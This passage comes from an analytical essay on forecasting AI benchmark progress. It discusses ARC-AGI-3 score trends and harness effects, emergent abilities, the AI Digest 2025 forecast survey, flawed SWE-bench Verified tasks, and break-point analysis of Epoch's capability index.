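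The log-odds line from 9 July would have reached 90% by the end of the year. The Algorithmic Bridge's July essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* also extrapolated that models would saturate the benchmark by then.

Scores near zero are too noisy to establish a trend. ARC Prize's semi-private set, which it uses for official scores, has 55 games, so 0.50% equals about a quarter of one game played at full efficiency. Full marks on one more game would have raised the score to 2.3% and the log-odds by 1.6, as much as six weeks of average progress. The starting point is also uncertain. At launch, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best score, and 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize later revised the Opus 4.6 figure to 0.50%, raising its log-odds by 0.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models tested, so there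 was still no upward trend, even in log-odds.

The line also joins models from different developers. OpenAI's models alone scored 0.26% in March, 7.78% in July and 62.7% in September, so the log-odds of their scores rose by 1.0 a month and then by 1.7 a month. Developers may also differ in how much they prepare for one kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports smaller gains for Opus 5 on a separate private puzzle test, which raises the possibility that Anthropic had targeted the ARC-AGI format.

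The test also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5% and a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. To save an estimated $40,000, the foundation did not retest the six earlier models, so some of the rise from the March scores may come from the new prompt.

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both how many games a model solves and how efficiently it solves them. A model could score 30% by solving every game with nearly twice as many actions as the human baseline, or by solving fewer games more efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people collectively solved every game. The S-curve can still describe such scores, but their log-odds no longer correspond to the odds of solving a task.

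On ARC-AGI-2 the pace was less steady. The log-odds rose by about 0.5 a month until November 2025, by 0.8 a month until February 2026, and by only 0.2 a month from then until September. (Choosing a different kind of record changes this somewhat: ARC Prize credited a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro with 54% in December 2025, well above the best unaided model.)

A slowdown in ability probably didn't cause the weak gains on ARC-AGI-2 since February. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%, but its best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. More likely, the last few ARC-AGI-2 tasks are much harder than a simple S-curve implies, or models still make occasional careless mistakes. There is also little left to measure. The test set has 120 tasks, so the rise from 92.5% to 95.0% amounts to three tasks.

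### Are the jumps real?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about a similar pattern, in which abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found similar patterns on many other tasks and in several families of models.

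Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. If an answer has L parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. As p improves steadily, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

In ARC-AGI, one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, which is unrealistic, a model that gets 95% of cells right would have a 0.6% chance of solving a 100-cell grid. That chance would rise to 37% at 99% accuracy per cell and 90% at 99.9%. A researcher who recorded the share of correct cells would see a small improvement where the official score shows a jump.

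Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sharp rise became a smooth one. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy was above chance. In a review of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

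The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 can have the same effect. If a model completed every level but took eight times as many actions as the human baseline, and each successor halved that number, their scores would be 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The organisers also planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, which would reduce the first score to zero.

However, this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to solve games but use many more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra, under the more favourable of two test set-ups, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. So each game may have a real threshold, which a model crosses when it understands the rules. The overall score can still rise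 gradually, because models cross that threshold at different times on different games.

A jump that depends on the metric can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so users may care about the date when a model gets every line right. A smoother metric also doesn't automatically solve the forecasting problem, because a forecaster would need to measure it in advance, predict how it will grow, and know how it translates into the final score. In the ARC-AGI illustration, if a model gets 99.9% of cells correct, a forecast of 99% would be off by less than one point on the smooth metric and by more than 50 points on the official one.

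More recent work suggests that luck in training plays a part. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, most copies either learned the task or failed to, with few in between. The chance of learning the task changed gradually as models grew, but any one series of models could show a sudden breakthrough. This offers a middle position in the dispute, since the jump in an individual model is real but its probability changes smoothly. Frontier forecasts are affected because developers can rarely afford to train their largest models many times, so outsiders see the result of only one training run.

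### Forecasting before the steep part

Even if a benchmark's scores follow an S-curve perfectly, a forecaster can't tell much from its flat beginning. Suppose the record score starts at 0.5%. If it is 1.0% three months later, a straight line through the log-odds of the two scores reaches 50% after another 20 months. If the second score is 2.0% instead, the line takes 8 months to reach 50%, and if it is 0.7%, nearly four years. On a small test set, the differences among these second scores could easily be noise.

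Owen (2024) studied the problem in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, using eleven model architectures and training computation spanning five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computation, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, were off by 6 points on average, and his forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18. Scores were especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve began. Averaging across tasks helps because scores on different tasks start to rise steeply at different times. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, their scores tend to rise together, so the benchmark is more likely to surprise people.

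Later work has been, if anything, less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how well smaller models' results predict those of larger ones, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, the relationship was too noisy or did not follow a simple trend. They also found that seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

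These studies relate scores to model size or training compute, whereas a forecaster of ARC-AGI has to predict dates. That is harder still, because it also requires predicting what developers will build and when they will release it. A forecaster who sees scores near zero should therefore spread probability over a wide range of dates for when they will take off, and shouldn't treat the plateau as evidence that they will stay near zero.

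### One model, two scores

A model needs a harness to play ARC-AGI-3. This software shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer and carries over only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the developer to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

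| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 3.7 to the log-odds, equivalent to more than three months of progress at the average pace since March. With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

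OpenAI had complained about this loss of memory before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

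Those public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's official 30.16%. Sol had scored 7.78% on the semi-private games. If the two settings raised its log-odds there by as much as they did on the public games, it would have scored about 25%. Most of the apparent jump between 9 and 24 July would then disappear, although Opus 5 might also have done better with a harness suited to it.

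Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants a common test for all developers and thinks a truly general system should manage with the minimal harness. OpenAI wants the test to match how people use its models. A harness written for a particular game would be a more serious problem, but neither of these is. The Decoder describes an earlier test with Duke University in which a hand-crafted harness took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

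Comparing results from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% (Provider Adapter) with Sol's 7.8% (Standard harness) spread widely, including through the outlet's own launch coverage. ARC Prize has promised to label the two clearly, but its summary table lists only the higher figure for GPT-6, in the same column as Sol's 7.78%.

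A question that asks only for "the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026" therefore has two defensible answers. A forecaster who said 60% would be off by 3 points under one answer and 40 under the other. The question should specify the harness, the set of games, the spending limit, the page used to settle the result, and what happens if the organisers change the test before the deadline.

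## The AI Digest survey of 2025: forecasting through a sudden record

At the end of 2024, people in AI were arguing about whether progress was hitting a wall. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey that asked people to predict where several measures would stand on 31 December 2025. Three weeks after the survey opened, when about a third of the eventual respondents had answered, OpenAI announced o3, and the record on one of the survey's benchmarks rose from 2% to about 24%.

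### The forecasts and the outcomes

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering, though all questions were optional. The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, so the respondents were self-selected and already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organisers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

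| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
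| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the model's starting code and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Revenue is annualised by multiplying the latest month's figure by twelve.

The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH in 2022. The worst miss was 20 points, on Cybench, and the survey's own materials caused part of it. The organisers gave 35% as the record because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and cut the miss roughly in half. Some respondents also expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test, to avoid scrutiny.

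The revenue question had a similar problem, since its $4.7 billion baseline included an OpenAI figure from August. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 near $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so respondents would have guessed well short even with good data. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

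Two of the benchmark outcomes are less reliable than they appear in the table. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 72.6% and 24.5% scores come from rather different tests.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecast for a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The organisers resolved all three questions as yes. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster gets by saying 50% every time, though three related questions are a tiny sample. Because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the weapons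 question would resolve as ambiguous, but the final results count it as a yes. The organisers dropped a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI no longer rated it.

### A jump in the middle of the survey

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%, but it combined two groups that disagreed. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI reports that the median before o3 was "around 30%" below the final value and the median afterwards around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median, so the two medians were about 11% and 51%. The combined median was accurate partly because of when OpenAI announced o3. If the announcement had come two weeks later, more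 people would have answered before it, and the combined median would have been lower.

The first group made the same mistake as the MATH forecasters of 2021. They saw a score near the bottom of the scale and gave too little probability to a jump. The second group seems to have changed their forecasts by more than the new evidence justified.

Forecasters can easily over-update after a jump because it is strong evidence of where the record now stands but weak evidence of how fast it will rise from there. Going from 2% to 24% added 2.7 to the log-odds within weeks. Another gain of that size would have taken the record to 83%, but the log-odds rose by only another 0.8 over the whole of 2025. Some of the jump was presumably a one-off benefit of applying reasoning models to the problems for the first time, which later models could only refine.

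The survey's starting point of 24% was also too high. It was OpenAI's own result for o3, and the survey marked it as unconfirmed because nobody outside the company knew what the test had cost to run. Epoch AI, which produced the final 40.7% figure, measured o3 at no more than about 18.7%. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions, which is another reason to want an outside measurement. The first figure announced for a new model is often the developer's best one, so a forecaster should expect an independent test to give a somewhat lower score.

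This mismatch may account for most of the overshoot. A rise from 24% to 51% is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. The same gain from 18.7% leads to 43%, only about two points above the result. By this calculation, the later respondents judged the pace of progress quite well but started from too high a baseline. Few of them probably reasoned in log-odds, so the calculation only shows how much a five-point error in the starting figure can matter a year later.

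Even people who know the benchmark well forecast too high a score. The Epoch AI review describes its writer's May 2025 expectation that the record would clearly exceed 50% by December, with 75% a reasonable guess. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle both should score 75%. But a problem's level didn't determine whether models could solve it, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The writer also thinks the o3 result made the forecast higher.

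A sensible response to a jump is to raise the forecast's starting point, with a discount for the likely result of an independent test, and to change the expected pace only slightly until more models appear. The forecast's spread should widen, because the pace may really have changed.

### Coverage of the 80% intervals

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. The shares of these intervals that contained the outcome, from Epoch AI, are as follows.

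| Question | People who answered | Valid intervals | Contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 317 | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| Company revenue | 317 | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, as did about 81% of those on the five benchmarks. Both figures are close to the intended 80%, but the intervals amount to closer to seven separate tests than 906, which makes the result less impressive.

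Take the revenue question. If 111 calibrated forecasters gave intervals for 111 unrelated quantities, coverage as low as 57.7% would practically never happen. But all 111 were forecasting the same number. Had revenue come in at $20 billion, many of the 47 intervals that missed would probably have been right, all at once. A standard formula for the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth is

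n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ were 0.3, the 111 intervals would be worth about three independent ones, and a million intervals would be worth no more than that. So 57.7% doesn't prove overconfidence, just as 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove excessive caution. Calibrated forecasters would see high coverage on most questions and very low coverage on the occasional surprise. The seven questions are not independent either, because the same few models set most of the benchmark records.

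Depending on the question, only 35% to 39% of respondents gave a valid interval. They may have been the more practised forecasters, who know that intervals should be wide, in which case the coverage figures are too high for the group as a whole. On revenue, 64 of the 317 respondents gave a valid interval that contained the outcome, and 206 gave no valid interval. Coverage among all 317 could have been anywhere between 20% and 85%, depending on what those 206 would have written.

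The survey's headline forecast was the median of the respondents' medians, given without an interval. The spread of those medians shows how much respondents disagreed, but they could all have given the same median and still been very unsure of it.

### Why SWE-bench Verified fell short

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model is given the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents expected 12% of the tasks to remain unsolved, and 19% did. In log-odds, where each point counts for more near the top of the scale, this 7-point miss was about as large as the 13-point miss on OSWorld.

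Others were too optimistic as well. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The February 2025 forecast in Metaculus' *AI Survey* was closer, at 77.3%, but came from only four people.

The respondents had decent reasons for expecting rapid progress. Reasoning models are good at code, developers were competing on this benchmark, and scores tend to climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Several respondents started from o3's reported 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that this figure didn't count, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each task and the question allowed only one. Under the question's rules, the record at the end of December was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same gain from 62%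 gives 82.5%, within two points of the result. As with FrontierMath, an inflated score for o3 might explain most of the error, at least among respondents who relied on it. People who answered early saw a starting value of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts.

Faulty tasks are another possible explanation. If some tests reject correct solutions, even a perfect programmer will score less than 100%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) looked at the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. Brand and Denain checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to the rest of the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Their range of 5% to 10% would still allow scores of roughly 90% to 95%, well above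 80.9%, and Epoch AI relied on that range when it doubted that faulty tasks had held the scores down.

OpenAI found many more faults. In February 2026, after the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, it published an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One, for example, fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining flawed tasks had miscellaneous faults.

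The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because they gave trouble. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, still well above Brand and Denain's upper figure. OpenAI's count deserves more weight because OpenAI had many more reviewers and a larger sample, and was criticising a set of tasks it had itself curated in 2024. Epoch AI's page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still quotes the 5–10% estimate.

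If nobody could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. For a while scores seemed to have reached a ceiling near that level, with three strong models within half a point of each other. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later.

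In April 2026, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Earlier results had also suggested that models could solve some flawed tasks. Epoch AI found that 87% of the tasks were solved at least once across its own runs of many models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers thought almost impossible.

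A model can pass an unfair test by guessing what the test's author wanted or by remembering the original solution. The tasks come from public code, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains the rise to 93.9%. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's evidence, the company had a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to have been memorised, and also used a rule-based check for copied code. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the developer and relies partly on the developer's own model.

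The flawed tests probably slowed the rise in scores in late 2025 without setting a firm limit. The record passed the forecast of 88% on 7 April 2026, a little over three months after the deadline, so the forecast was less wrong about the timing than about the score.

### Forecasting with an uncertain ceiling

One way to allow for faulty tasks is to treat the sound tasks and the flawed ones separately. Let f be the flawed share of the benchmark, s the model's success rate on sound tasks, and h its success rate on flawed ones. Then

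score = (1 − f)s + fh

When h is zero, the score cannot exceed 1 − f, the ceiling in the ordinary sense. The table shows the scores of a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks.

| Flawed share | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (middle of the Epoch range) | 87.9% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| 16.4% (OpenAI's count) | 79.4% | 87.6% | 94.2% |

The 95% figure is invented, but the bottom row is close to the actual scores of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. So scores can plateau near 80% and then rise to 94% even if models hardly improve on the sound tasks. The top left figure is almost exactly the survey's median forecast.

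A forecaster doesn't know f or h, and so needs a probability distribution for each. Audits give some idea of f. For h, it helps to count the tasks that at least one model has solved, because a single model may eventually solve them all. A tight cluster of scores from several developers is weaker evidence of a ceiling, since rival models are often about equally good even without one.

A forecaster who treated the ceiling as certain in early 2026, ruling out any score above 84%, would have received a log score of minus infinity in April. Giving 20% weight to a second forecast with no ceiling would have prevented this, because the combined forecast's log score can never be more than ln 5 (about 1.6) below the second forecast's.

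Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are also hard to interpret when the ceiling is unknown. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, had built a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. By that method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimated 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to level off at some unknown point below 100%, so the horizons "could really be anything".

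Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the tests. This doesn't affect forecasts of the score, but it does affect what people should conclude from the score about useful programming.

Replacing a flawed benchmark may not solve the problem for long. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but scores on that set's public tasks have also risen, from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic still uses the older benchmark, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section on both benchmarks.

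### Short and long timelines, and the 2026 edition

Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy scores on the survey's leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

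This limits what we can learn from the survey about longer-term predictions. The AI Futures Project remarks that because the forecasts were about right and the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030, the results "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date. People who expected it later could make the same argument for their own dates. Someone can also expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs, and one year of scores isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

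The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and closed it on 25 January. They don't seem to have published interim results. Traders on Manifold have bet on some of the same questions, including how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* showed a 53% chance of a doubling time under four months and a 5% chance of one over seven months.

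## Epoch's capability index: telling a change of trend from noise

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index hardly moved for almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, then rose nearly 16 points in under ten months. Because the index pools dozens of benchmarks, the floor or ceiling of one test can't explain this pattern, though it could for ARC-AGI. Forecasters usually have only a handful of records from which to judge whether the pace of progress has changed or the scores are just noisy.

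### One scale for many benchmarks

Many pairs of models have few benchmarks in common, because evaluators move on to harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare such models. Ho, Denain and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

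In an invented example, model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 95% on it and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, but both can be compared with B. In log-odds, B is 1.9 above A on the easy benchmark and C is 1.0 above B on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, C is 2.9 above A.

The real method does this for all the models at once. Each model gets an ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The S-curve from the ARC-AGI section turns these into a predicted score for every pair. A computer then adjusts all 255 values to minimise

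Σ (actual score − predicted score)²

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Release dates and training computation play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

Many different scales fit the scores equally well. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

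The public index uses different units from the paper. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 index points. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which shifts earlier scores. For example, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

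### What one number leaves out

The fit predicts individual scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions mostly reflect specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability implies and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Because the index is a single number, it doesn't show these differences, and it also leaves out speed and price.

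The result depends on which benchmarks are included, and the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. Ho and colleagues tested how much the selection matters by refitting the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The record rose 0.55 units a year with all the benchmarks included, and between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials, so the general pace doesn't depend on one or two tests.

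They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't, about a fifth of a year's progress. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

### The stall of 2023–24

In the edition of the index that covers models up to December 2025, GPT-4 has 125.80 and Claude 3 Opus, which took the record on 29 February 2024, has 126.57. The record had risen 0.77 points in 352 days. OpenAI released o1 another 292 days later, and extending the line to that date gives

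126.57 + 0.77 × 292/352 = 127.2

o1 scored 142.3. The forecast would have been 15 points too low, about as much as the record now gains in a year. (Nobody actually made this forecast, since Epoch AI hadn't yet built the index.)

The slope of the line was never reliable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 90% intervals of 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4 and 118.3 to 131.0 for Claude 3 Opus. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for the true gain would be about −10 to +12 points. The narrower intervals in the September 2026 edition reduce that range to −5 to +6. Progress at the frontier probably was slow that year, but a forecaster couldn't have distinguished a slope of 0.8 from one of 5.

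The starting point was also unlucky. The record had been 118.6 for a year before GPT-4 raised it by 7 points in a day. A line that starts at GPT-4 leaves out that jump and includes only the slow year after it. A line fitted to all six records from December 2021 to February 2024 rises 9 points a year and forecasts 137.1 for o1's release date, only 5 points too low.

### Fitting two lines

To look for a regime change, Epoch AI kept only the models that set a record, 17 of them between December 2021 and November 2025. Its analysts then fitted two straight lines that meet at some date τ:

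record at time t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before that date and b + c after it. For any given τ, least squares finds the best a, b and c. The analysts tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra complexity. The typical error across the 17 records is 3.7 points with a single line and 2.8 with two joined lines. Epoch AI compared the models using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, which favoured the two-line model by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. These figures probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because both criteria count the break date as one ordinary parameter, even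 though searching thousands of dates gives the model more chances to fit noise.

The analysts also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times and refit it each time. The middle 90% of results ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. So the record very probably sped up, but the date of the change was uncertain by 17 months, even with more than a year and a half of later data.

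Ho and colleagues found a similar result with their own data. Their break also falls in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 index points. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the 2 they had chosen as the threshold for declaring an acceleration. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. The uncertainty in the ratio is far larger than 0.05, so the near miss reflects the choice of threshold more than it reflects AI progress.

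The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which is hard to explain if those models caused the speed-up. The method may be partly responsible. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so they have to start bending before it. The separate trend that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models is steeper than the one for other models and starts higher, by 4.7 points on 12 September 2024. This suggests both a jump and a change of trend. But the analysts sorted the models into two groups with hindsight, and a forecaster that September had only two reasoning models to work with, o1-preview and o1-mini.

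The change may also have been gradual. Epoch AI didn't compare its two-line model with a smoothly accelerating curve, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter article about the paper, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. It is also unclear how widely the speed-up applies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of capability and finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. It adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can more easily train models on problems with checkable answers.

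### What an alarm is worth

The analysis above covers a change that happened long ago. Forecasters need to detect a change while it is under way, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. They created models whose abilities rose steadily and then, from a chosen date, rose faster. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and ran the full method on those scores. The method flagged an acceleration if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

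With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all the models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the procedure detected larger accelerations hardly any faster.

Real data may be noisier than the simulation. The paper's example of noise in a model's ability is 0.05 units, or about 1.2 index points, but the records typically lie 2.8 points from the two-line fit. The estimate of two to three months is therefore probably optimistic.

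The bigger problem is false alarms. When the simulated models didn't accelerate at all, the procedure still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Bayes' rule shows what a single alarm is worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the procedure would catch a real doubling 80% of the time. Both figures are invented. After an alarm,

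P(doubled | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.19

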